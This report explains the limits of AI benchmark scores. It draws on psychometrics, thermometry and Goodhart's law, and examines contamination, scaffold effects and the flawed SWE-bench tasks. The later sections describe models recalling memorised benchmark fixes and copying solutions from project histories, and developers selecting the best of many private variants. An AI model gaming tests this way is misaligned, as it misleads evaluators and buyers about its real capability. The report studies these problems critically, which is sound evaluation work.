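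*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Their results on long additions fell into separate clusters, even when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure of each model's worst token. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. These experiments used small models, so they don't show how often large ones change abruptly. A textbook chapter in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of such changes as contested.

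*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that when choosing a score, we should consider what it shows about mastery of the task, as well as whether it changes smoothly. An accountant has little use for a sum with one wrong digit, so exact match is the right scoring rule for that purpose.

Equal gains on a smooth curve may not be equal improvements either. The per-token gains in the table shrink from 5 to 3 percentage points, but in log-odds they grow from 0.75 to 0.95. Schaeffer and colleagues gave good reason to doubt that a jump in a score means a jump in the model's ability, but they didn't find the correct scale for the size of the improvement, which their argument didn't require.

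### IQ and the Flynn effect

Psychologists have been trying to measure human ability for over a century and face the same difficulty. Test designers set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are, at 15. In the classical method, they rank people by raw score and assign IQs so that the results follow a bell curve.

Psychologists decided to treat the steps on the IQ scale as equal. A person who goes from 100 to 115 overtakes about 34% of the population, and one who goes from 130 to 145 overtakes about 2%, but both gain 15 points. If psychologists had used percentile ranks instead, the first gain would be about 16 times the second. We can't tell from either scale which person's intelligence grew more.

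IQ scores also rose a great deal during the 20th century, a trend psychologists call the Flynn effect. The average American score rose about 3 points a decade, and the average score of Dutch conscripts rose 21 points between 1952 and 1982. The psychologist Ulric Neisser estimated that the average American of 1932 would have scored about 80 by the standards of 1997, and that nearly a quarter of Americans in 1932 would have counted as deficient by those standards.

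Few people believe that a quarter of Americans in 1932 were intellectually disabled. In 1987 Flynn concluded that the tests measured only a minor kind of abstract problem-solving, because a real rise in intelligence that large should have transformed society. He later argued instead that modern life had accustomed people to abstract and hypothetical thinking. Other researchers credit better nutrition or schooling. Practice explains at most part of the rise, since children who retake a test usually gain only five or six points. Scores in vocabulary and arithmetic, which schools teach directly, rose relatively little.

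Researchers can agree on how many points scores rose but disagree about what the increase reflects and how much it matters. A claim about AI can be disputed in the same way even when everyone accepts the benchmark results.

### Whether ability is a quantity at all

The Australian psychologist Joel Michell thinks there is a more basic problem than the choice of units. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997), Michell distinguishes two tasks. Scientists have to show that an attribute is quantitative, meaning that differences between its levels have sizes that can be compared, and they have to build procedures that estimate those sizes. In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (2000), Michell charged that psychometricians, who design and analyse mental tests, had skipped the first task by assuming that abilities were quantities without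 seriously testing the assumption, and had hidden the omission behind a loose definition of measurement.

Michell proposed a way to test it, called additive conjoint measurement, which looks at how two attributes jointly affect a result. Applied to AI models, it could work like this:

1. Model A does as well on easy questions as model B does on medium ones. The step from A to B therefore makes up for the step from easy to medium.
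2. Model B does as well on easy questions as model C does on medium ones. The step from B to C makes up for the same increase in difficulty, so the two steps in ability are equal.
3. The result must hold for other questions too. If A on hard questions matches B on very hard ones, then B on hard questions must match C on very hard ones.

If the third condition fails, no assignment of numbers to ability and difficulty can make success depend only on the difference between them. If it and similar conditions hold, the data determine which steps on the scale are equal, without anyone having to choose between percentages and log-odds.

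Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied in 2004, in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*. They accepted that Michell's criticism applied to older methods that simply add up marks, but argued that it was largely irrelevant to item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate people's ability and questions' difficulty together. These models use probabilities because real answers contain errors, and researchers can test the assumption that ability is a quantity only together with the models' other assumptions. Michell answered, in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, that he was criticizing psychometricians, not their models.

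Scientists rarely test one assumption in isolation, so it would be unfair to demand that only of psychologists. But when a model that assumes equal steps fits the data well, that doesn't show the steps are equal if a model with unequal steps would fit about as well.

In later work, Michell argued that abilities probably aren't quantities. He argued that moderately difficult mathematics takes a different kind of knowledge from very difficult mathematics, so the gaps between levels have no common measure. Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, objects that this treats an ability as just a collection of skills. Many psychometricians think of an ability as an underlying cause of those skills, and a single cause could vary in amount even if its effects are very different.

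Larroulet Philippi also notices that Michell's picture casts doubt on the order of scores as well as the intervals between them. If mathematical ability is just a set of skills, and two students each have a skill the other lacks, there is no fact about who has more ability. The same would be true of two AI models with different strengths.

### Lewis's argument that capability has no good axis

In the August essay *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) applies these doubts to AI. Lewis argues that we need to plot capability on an interval scale to tell whether AI is improving exponentially or stalling, and that we have no such scale.

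As with the school exam, a loose link between the score and what we care about is enough for a ranking. Lewis argues that we can compare the sizes of gains only if the score follows the tested skill almost like a physical law, and that skill is almost the same as what we care about. Lewis thinks no AI measure meets this standard for capability.

Chess is a hard case for this view, because being good at chess seems to be much the same as winning. Player ratings have equal steps in one sense. Doubling a rating gap that gives the stronger player a 73% chance of winning raises that chance to 88%, whatever the players' level. But the best chess programs now never lose to people, so by the odds of winning they are infinitely better. Lewis suspects that we would hesitate to say so, since much of the programs' advantage comes from never making a clear mistake. Someone who cares only about results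 could accept this, but would then be measuring the odds of winning rather than the quality of play.

Lewis makes similar objections to the ECI, whose intervals depend on assumptions in its statistical model, and to time horizons, which may grow exponentially even if ability doesn't.

Lewis is tempted to stop talking about capability and talk only about particular measures, but rejects this option. We know that the dollar value of birthday presents is a bad measure of how happy a childhood was, even though we have no exact definition of a happy childhood. We can sometimes compare gaps as well. Most people would agree that Iceland is more democratic than the United States, that the United States is more democratic than North Korea, and that the second gap is much larger.

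It can still be reasonable to call an advance bigger than the last one when the difference is obvious, even without a unit. Such judgements are less useful in the disputes people most want to settle because, as Lewis says, intuitions about AI differ widely. Lewis recommends arguing about specific questions in their own terms, such as the number of security incidents or the price of insurance against them. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier post on the same difficulty, suggests tracking milestones and comparing sample outputs from old and new models side by side.

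### How temperature got its scale

Lewis makes a good case that today's scales don't have equal steps for capability, but a future scale might. Temperature once had a similar problem, and *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang, describes how it got a scale.

People could feel that one thing was hotter than another long before they could say by how much. According to NYU's lecture slides on the book *Inventing Temperature*, Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that each thermometer maker kept a private standard. Makers needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. Even boiling water was unreliable at first. Granados Mateo recounts in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that the Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the air, and the water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled.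 Scientists eventually got a dependable fixed point by using steam at a specified pressure.

Fixed points didn't determine how to space the degrees between them. If we set thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water to agree at 0 and 100, they disagree in between, as these readings from the NYU slides show.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
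| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

If a mercury thermometer shows a room warming steadily, a water thermometer shows it warming faster and faster. It seems we would already need a correct thermometer to find out which liquid expands evenly. The physicist Ernst Mach concluded that there was no fact about which liquid does, and that scientists had to choose one.

De Luc tried to avoid this circularity by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating what the temperature should be. When the calculated temperature was 40, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, so De Luc favoured mercury. But he had assumed that each extra degree takes the same amount of heat, which John Dalton disputed. People who prefer one AI scale because it makes progress look steady have less justification than De Luc, who at least had a theory of why the steps should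 be equal.

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault applied a more modest test, whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from two kinds of glass read 360.5 and 354 degrees when an air thermometer read 350. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other. This agreement gave scientists a good reason to rely on air thermometers, though it didn't prove that air expands evenly. William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) later defined temperature through the theory of heat engines, and experiments with gases connected that definition to real thermometers.

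Chang calls this epistemic iteration. Scientists start with a standard they know is imperfect, use it to make discoveries, and use the discoveries to correct the standard.

### Whether AI could follow the same path

We can treat AI measures like the three liquids by setting GPT-4 to 0 and Claude Opus 4.6 to 100 on each, using the ECI scores and time horizons from the start of this report.

| Model | ECI | Logarithm of time horizon | Time horizon in hours |
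|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o1 | 57 | 44 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 83 | 73 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

As with the thermometers, all three columns agree on the order, but two are fairly close together and one is far away. The first two columns differ by up to 13 points, compared with 6 for mercury and alcohol, while ECI and hours differ by up to 58. The agreement between the first two is encouraging, but it can't show that either has equal steps, just as alcohol's near agreement with mercury didn't show that mercury was right.

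The fixed points are also much less certain than De Luc's. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. GPT-5 would be at 88 in the middle column if the true figure were 5 hours, and at 55 if it were 66 hours. Better measurement could fix this. A developer can store a model and run it again unchanged, so it is a more repeatable reference than De Luc's water, as long as testers specify the scaffold as carefully as physicists specify the pressure.

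A more serious difference is that thermometers all respond to one property, whereas an AI model can be strong in one ability and weak in another. GPT-5, for example, got full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage. There may be no single quantity for a general scale to measure, though there might still be one for narrower abilities. Physicists also had a theory of heat that explained why some instruments were better than others. AI researchers have found laws for how a model's prediction error falls with more computing power, but these laws don't show how much capability a given fall in error adds. Developers can also train models for the tests, which has no equivalent in measuring the temperature of water.

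Larroulet Philippi thinks the measurement of earthquakes is a closer precedent for the human sciences, and it may be for AI too. Early earthquake scales combined very different effects, such as panic, fallen plaster and cracks in the ground. In 1935 Charles Richter instead compared the largest swing each earthquake produced on a standard instrument. He corrected for distance and other influences, and took an earthquake's size to be whatever caused the remaining differences. This idea could be tested, because it implied that instruments in different places should give the same earthquake the same size, and that the ratio between two earthquakes' readings should be the same at every distance. Richter's first scale worked only for Southern California, and seismologists learned a great deal by finding out where it failed.

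AI researchers could test any proposed scale in a similar way. Suppose they claim that log-odds measure programming ability in equal steps, and that a change in task difficulty shifts every model's log-odds by the same amount. Two models score 75% and 50% on one set of tasks, so the stronger model's odds of success are three times the weaker model's. If the weaker model scores 20% on a harder set, the stronger one should score about 43%, and a score of 60% would count against the scale.

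It would help even more to predict how hard a task is before any model attempts it. Larroulet Philippi describes a reading test, Lexile, whose designers calculate a passage's difficulty from the length of its sentences and the rarity of its words. For AI tasks, one candidate predictor is how long a human takes, but Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, which suggests that human time doesn't yet predict difficulty across the whole range.

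## Checking that a test measures the capability it names

A scale with equal steps would still mislead us if it measured the wrong thing. A benchmark for reasoning might mostly reward models for remembering facts or formatting answers correctly. Its scores could then rise a lot without any improvement in reasoning. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test's scores reflect what the test is meant to measure.

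The term comes from a committee of the American Psychological Association, which worked out in the early 1950s what test developers should investigate before publishing a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained how to gather evidence for it. Some kinds of evidence were already familiar:

- **Content.** The questions are a fair sample of what the test is about. A spelling test should draw on all the words that pupils are expected to know, not only the short ones.
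- **Agreement with other measures.** A multiple-choice spelling test can replace dictation if pupils who do well on one also do well on the other.
- **Prediction of outcomes.** An employer doesn't care whether applicants can arrange blocks, but a block test is useful if its scores predict how well people do the job.

These checks are enough when everyone accepts some list of content or some outcome as the standard. Nobody has such a standard for anxiety or reasoning. For such cases, Cronbach and Meehl proposed working out what else should be true if the test measures the construct, and then checking many of those predictions.

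In their example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. In further studies, high scorers seem tense to their friends and think less clearly after painful electric shocks, as we would expect of anxious people. The scores have almost no relation to social class or career aims, which is evidence against ambition. Together, these results make anxiety the better explanation, though none is conclusive alone.

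Cronbach and Meehl concluded that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A benchmark can be valid for showing which model is better at school mathematics but not for showing which would make better medical decisions.

### Whether tests with the same name agree

If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, they should rank models in a similar order. They should also agree with each other more than either agrees with a test of something else. Psychologists call the first property convergent validity and the second discriminant validity.

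Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked both by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure and compared how each benchmark ranked the models. They left eight benchmarks out of the main analysis, four because they were saturated and four because answer formatting had distorted the results.

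Benchmarks for the same capability mostly agreed. But reasoning benchmarks often agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with each other. A higher score on a reasoning benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model has improved at reasoning in particular.

This doesn't show that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability. Ranking the children in a primary school by reading score or by height would give a similar order, because older children are taller and read better. Reasoning and knowledge may also improve together because developers improve everything at once. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate out this kind of general ability.

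They also found that the results of two benchmarks with the same answer format and scoring method tended to agree, and that this effect was about twice as strong as the effect of measuring the same concept.

The BBQ benchmark seems to be mislabeled as a test of social bias. For example, a question might say only that Maria and John go to the gym, then ask which of them is strong. The right answer is that we can't tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy scores ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks did than like other bias benchmarks. Developers often report no other bias result, so a model that has only improved at reasoning could appear to have become less biased.

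The method can also confirm that a test measures something distinct. Researchers designed tests of over-refusal, the tendency to reject harmless requests, because tests of whether models refuse harmful requests couldn't detect it. Desai and colleagues found that models that did well on one kind of test tended to do badly on the other, as the designers would have expected.

### Separating capability from model size

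Model size, usually measured by the number of parameters, could play the same role as age in the school example. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) tried to separate size from capability using the results of 4,395 models on 19 kinds of task from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. The tasks include detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects.

Kearns compared a new method with two existing ones. Psychologists use one of the existing methods, the latent factor model, to study human abilities. It treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus an error specific to that test, and it doesn't account for the size of the AI model. When Kearns fitted a latent factor model to the raw scores, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and larger AI models tended to score higher on that factor.

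Observational scaling laws, which come from computer science, compress the scores into a few components, relate those components to model scale, and use them to predict results on other tasks. They don't account for errors specific to one test. A single component dominated here too, and Kearns argues that both methods were largely measuring model size.

The new method, the structured capabilities model, works in three steps:

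1. It corrects each score for guessing and converts it to log-odds.
2. It lets a model's size influence several hidden capabilities.
3. It lets those capabilities influence the scores, with a separate error for each task.

This produced three main capabilities, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first was strongest in simple counting and parsing, the second in tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third in tasks with many steps.

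Kearns then tested whether these capabilities could predict results on a task the method had not seen. For each task in turn, Kearns fitted the prediction to the lowest 80% of scores and used it to predict the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between 1.16 and 1.47 was not statistically significant, and a single task accounted for about 70% of it.

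The results also support the argument about size less than Kearns suggests. When Kearns converted the scores to log-odds without adjusting for size, the three main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before. So the dominant factor broke up mainly because of the conversion to log-odds. Removing the effect of size also lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48. Something else must make the scores correlate, perhaps the quality of the training data, a real general ability, or the multiple-choice format that all the tasks share.

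Still, the comparison suggests a way to check a developer's claim of a breakthrough in reasoning. We can look at whether the model gained more on reasoning tests than on unrelated ones, and whether it beats other models of its size.

### How researchers build benchmarks

Many benchmarks come with little evidence that they measure what they claim to. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, drawn from 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut the pool to 2,189 papers, and a language model cut it to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then made the final selection and answered a standard set of questions about each paper.

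About 22% of the papers did not define what they were measuring. Nearly half of the rest used a contested definition, as is common for concepts such as "harmlessness". Only about 41% of the benchmarks therefore had a widely accepted definition.

The choice of tasks was often weak too. About 12% of the papers took all their tasks from datasets that were easily available, and another 27% took some of their tasks from such datasets. This can make a test unrepresentative. For example, questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so they don't measure how accurately a model calculates with harder numbers.

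Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. About 53% gave any evidence of construct validity.

The exact percentages are less certain than they look. One reviewer usually assessed each paper, and when a second reviewer checked 46 of them, the two agreed only moderately. The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish outside these conferences. But the gaps are too large for a few disputed judgements to explain.

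Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations, which also work as a checklist for someone reading about a benchmark:

1. **Define the construct.** State what it includes and leaves out, and measure its parts separately.
2. **Measure only the construct.** If answers need a special format, for example, test separately whether models can produce it.
3. **Choose representative tasks.** Sample from the whole range, check the questions, and include reworded versions.
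4. **Explain any reuse of old data.** Describe its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.
5. **Prepare for contamination.** Keep some questions private, in case the public ones end up in training data.
6. **Use statistics.** Report the number of questions and the uncertainty in the scores.
7. **Study the errors.** Find out whether models fail because they lack the capability or for some other reason.
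8. **Justify the claim.** Explain why these tasks and this scoring rule are good evidence about the construct.

### How much the set-up changes a score

Even a well-designed benchmark can give the same model different scores. Epoch AI ran the open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, with different prompts and randomness settings. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Scores varied about as much when Epoch AI repeated the test without changing anything, so the different prompts may not have caused the range.

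The scaffold matters more when a model has to carry out a long task. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, switching scaffolds changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

The way a tester connects to the model can also affect its score. The developer MiniMax reports that scores on the tau-bench benchmark differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface and a standard one. Epoch AI found that some companies that host open models cut answers short or returned error messages instead. At one provider, the setting for how hard the model should reason never reached the model, so all three levels performed the same.

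Some published scores are reliable despite these problems. When Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA results with its independent runs, most matched closely. But GPQA is simple to run, so we should expect less agreement on tests that need a scaffold.

If a model gets about 77% on 198 questions, the standard error from the limited number of questions is about 3 points. The table gives the approximate gap between two models' scores needed for 95% confidence that the models differ, assuming one run per model, the same set-up throughout and independent errors.

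| Number of questions | To show that one model is better than another | To show that the second of two gains was larger |
|---|---|---|
| 198 | 8 points | 14 points |
| 500 | 5 points | 9 points |

The last column is for claims that progress has sped up. Such a claim depends on three scores, and an error in the middle one counts twice because it makes one gain look larger and the other smaller. Suppose three successive models score 60%, 66% and 77% on GPQA Diamond. The gains are 6 and 11 points, but noise in the scores could easily account for the 5-point difference.

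Comparing two models question by question can be more precise than comparing their total scores. Suppose model B answers 10 more of the 198 questions correctly than model A, a gap of 5 percentage points. If B alone is right on 15 questions and A alone is right on 5, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. If the same gap comes from B alone being right on 35 and A alone on 25, it would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

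Adding questions to a test doesn't make scores comparable if the models had different set-ups. A 10-point lead on SWE-bench Verified is weak evidence that one model is better if each developer used its own scaffold, since the scaffold alone can make that much difference. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists details that evaluators should report, including the exact model version, how they accessed it, its settings and tools, its compute limits, and the prompts. We should be reluctant to compare two scores reported without these details unless the gap between them is very large.

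### Tests made for people

Developers often report how well a model does on exams for people, such as the bar exam that American lawyers have to pass. The exam tests only part of what a lawyer does, but when people take it, examiners usually don't need to test the rest. A person who can pass has almost always spent years studying law, and probably also has untested skills such as knowing to cite only real cases.

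As with Deep Blue and chess, a language model may do well on the exam without having the other skills. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares giving AI a human test to attaching a heart monitor to a robot arm. The monitor might show a number, but if it showed zero, we wouldn't conclude that the robot had died.

The technical requirement is called measurement invariance, which means that the test works in the same way for both groups. In a simple version, the result on question i is

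result = αᵢ + λᵢ × ability + error

where αᵢ is a baseline for the question and λᵢ is how strongly the result depends on the ability. To compare people's scores with models' scores, we need α and λ to be the same for both. Suppose people who can recite a legal rule can usually also apply it to a messy set of facts, while a model recites nearly every rule but applies them poorly. A person and a model could then get the same total mark with very different abilities.

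A machine can easily get a human-looking score on a personality test. Many of these tests use a scale from 1 to 5 and reverse the scoring for half the questions, so that agreeing with "I am talkative" and disagreeing with "I am quiet" both count as outgoing. A program that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on half the questions and 2 on the rest. Its average is 3, close to that of a typical person, although it has no personality. It would also get the same result every time. As *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) points out, a test has to be reliable to be valid, but reliability alone is not enough.

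Sühr and colleagues worry that exam results lead people to trust AI too much. They mention three lawyers whom a Wyoming judge sanctioned for citing fake cases that an AI had generated. The example is only partly convincing, since the lawyers had presumably passed a bar exam and still failed to check the cases.

There is a good argument for still using such tests to compare models. Researchers who rebuilt two well-known image benchmarks with new pictures found that accuracy changed but the ranking of the models stayed much the same. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking, but say that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. A higher bar exam score is therefore some evidence that a new model is better than the last one at legal questions, but much weaker evidence that the new model is as good as a lawyer with the same score.

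Researchers could check whether the exam works for models by giving many of them both the exam and a set of legal research tasks, then counting the cases each model invents. If models with higher exam scores reliably invented fewer cases, the exam would be a useful guide to legal research skill in models too.

### One benchmark from construct to headline

Suppose a developer announces that its new model is much better at reasoning, citing a rise from 80% to 90% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school math word problems. Bean and colleagues use GSM8K as their worked example, and it does well on much of their checklist.

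The designers wanted to measure informal reasoning, so they chose problems that take several steps of basic arithmetic. They acknowledged that the problems also require reading comprehension, but did not measure it separately. A model could therefore score higher just by misreading fewer questions. Calculation errors can also affect scores. The designers gave their own model a calculator but did not make it part of the benchmark, so to compare an old model with a new one, we need to know whether both had one.

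The benchmark's choice of problems is a strength. People wrote them for the benchmark from varied starting ideas, which avoided the flaws an older dataset might have had, and others checked them. The designers also ran their models several times and reported how much the results varied. They did not include reworded versions of the problems or study the models' errors.

The test also had no private set of questions. When other researchers wrote new problems of the same kind, models did significantly worse on them, which suggests that some models had seen the originals in training. Before accepting the 10-point gain, we should ask for both models' scores on new problems. If those scores rose only from 76% to 80%, 4 points is the better estimate of the improvement.

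The final step, from school mathematics to reasoning in general, has the least support. The paper that introduced GSM8K explains how it improved on earlier collections of mathematics problems, but not how solving such problems relates to other kinds of reasoning. The developer could support the wider claim by showing similar gains on reasoning tests without mathematics, and smaller gains on tests of factual knowledge. Without that evidence, the developer should claim only that the new model solves more school mathematics problems.

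## Checking whether the score has become a target

A benchmark can measure the right capability when it is new and stop measuring it once developers work to raise their scores. Someone judging a claim of progress needs to know how much of the reported gain would remain on a test nobody had prepared for. That depends on how the score stopped reflecting the capability, and Goodhart's law covers several ways this can happen.

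### Four ways a score can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure can happen even when nobody behaves badly. A score reflects ability plus everything else that affected the result, such as luck or a set of questions that happened to suit the model. When we pick the model with the highest score, we select for those other factors as well as for ability.

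In the extremal case, the score tracks the capability over the usual range but not at the top. Programming benchmarks often check a model's code by running hidden tests. While scores are low, passing more tests mostly means fixing more bugs. Near the top, many of the remaining problems may have faulty tests that reject correct code, and a model can pass those problems only by guessing what the tests accept.

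Causal failure happens when someone raises the score in a way that doesn't improve the capability. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills, after which their marks on two tests are less closely correlated. A developer can do the same by drilling a model on multiple-choice questions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives another example. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are longer, but training a model to write at greater length doesn't make its answers better.

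Adversarial failure involves a second party with its own goals. According to a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Buyers use leaderboards to find good models, but developers want sales and may look for the easiest way to get a high rank.

These often occur together. A developer who trains on leaked questions raises the model's score without improving the capability being tested, and buyers who then choose the top-scoring model select for whoever had the most leaked questions.

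### How much a record score overstates ability

We can calculate the size of the regressional effect in a simple case. Suppose

score = ability + noise

where ability varies among models with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the noise also averages 0. Both follow a bell curve and are independent of each other. The expected ability of a model with a given score is then

expected ability = score × 1 ÷ (1 + variance of the noise)

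If the noise also has a variance of 1, a model selected with a score of 3 has an expected ability of 1.5. Models with an ability of 3 are very rare, so a score of 3 more often comes from a fairly good model that was fairly lucky. If the noise has a variance of 4, the expected ability is only 0.6.

On a single test, this shrinks every gap by the same proportion. With a noise variance of 1, models that score 2 and 3 have expected abilities of 1 and 1.5, so the order stays the same and the expected gap is half the gap in scores. Comparisons between two gains on that test also remain valid. But if the 2 came from a test with a noise variance of 1 and the 3 from one with a noise variance of 4, the expected abilities are 1 and 0.6, so the apparent improvement is probably a decline.

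Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, recommends choosing the model with one test and estimating its ability with another whose errors are independent. In the first example, the chosen model should score about 1.5 on the second test, so some drop after a record score is normal and isn't evidence of cheating.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because anyone who knows how noisy the score is can correct for the noise. But the correction above depends on the bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. If they are common enough, pushing the score higher can be useless or even harmful to the real goal.

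A few large errors can make the highest scores misleading. Suppose the score equals ability for 98% of models, but the other 2% were trained on the answers and score 5 points above their ability. A model that scores 2 almost certainly wasn't trained on the answers and has an ability of 2, but a model that scores 5 almost certainly was, and its expected ability is about 0. So it matters a great deal whether the errors in AI scores are mostly small and random or sometimes large and one-sided.

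### Contamination

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can greatly inflate the model's score. It can happen by accident, because language models train on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks are freely available.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) was an early check on scores from the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. Hugh Zhang and colleagues commissioned over 1,000 new problems, called GSM1k, and matched them to the originals on features such as how often people solved them. Some models scored up to about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. The drop tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the original questions, which suggests they had memorised some of it. But many of the best models of the time showed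 little or no drop. Contamination had distorted comparisons between models much more than it had exaggerated overall progress in school mathematics.

Developers can search the training data for test questions and delete them, but an exact search misses a lot. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reviews evidence that paraphrased questions get past text-matching filters, and that models can pick up a benchmark's content from other datasets derived from it. So a developer can honestly report that no test question appears in the training data even when the model is contaminated.

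### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how faulty questions and contamination can combine. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model sees the report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write a change that passes hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older version, with three checking each one. AI companies began routinely reporting their scores on it when they announced new models.

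In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the test problems caused the remaining failures.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the bug report didn't mention. In one case, the tests required a particular function name, so a correct fix failed if it used a different name. Other tests checked for extra features, as in one problem whose tests covered three bugs although its description included only one.

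The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3. It amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A perfect programmer who couldn't guess the hidden requirements would score at most about 84%, so a score of 90% would have been suspicious. The best models, at 80.9%, were already close to that ceiling.

Models could score above the ceiling if they remembered the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the report did not mention, and the model recalled in its written reasoning which version of the software had introduced it. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the top score rose over the previous six months.

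To test directly for memorization, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact problem details for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID number. Because GPT-5 had the answers, OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't revealed too much.

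These experiments prove that the models had seen some of the material, but they don't show how many points each model gained from it. OpenAI also reports evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen. This is enough to reject conclusions based on differences of a few points near 80%. It is much weaker evidence against large gains made at lower scores, before problems with faulty tests made up most of the problems left unsolved.

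OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation on 8 July (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249.

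A score of 80.3% means 587 passes, but by the engineers' count only 482 tasks were sound, so at least 105 of the passes must have been on broken tasks. Some of these tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. Models may also have copied some answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' recorded history of changes.

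The assumption least favourable to progress is that the early model passed no broken tasks and the later one passed all 249. The early model's 170 passes would then be 35% of the sound tasks, and the later model's remaining 338 passes would be 70%. Broken tasks alone therefore can't explain the rise, because the success rate on sound tasks at least roughly doubled. Copied answers to sound tasks could still account for some of that increase.

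### Choosing which version to submit

A developer can also get a misleading score without any leaked questions, by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Suppose a developer privately enters 27 equally good versions on a leaderboard where each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high on average. This is the regressional effect again, but here the developer can make it stronger or weaker by changing the number of versions entered.

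The number 27 comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025), which found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the voting site LMArena before it released Llama 4. A few large companies could test many versions and choose which scores to make public. They also received far more of the site's data on what users ask and prefer, which they could use in training. LMArena disputed parts of the paper. Votes that arrive after a model's release should gradually remove the part of its lead that was luck, but they won't remove an advantage from training on the voters' tastes.

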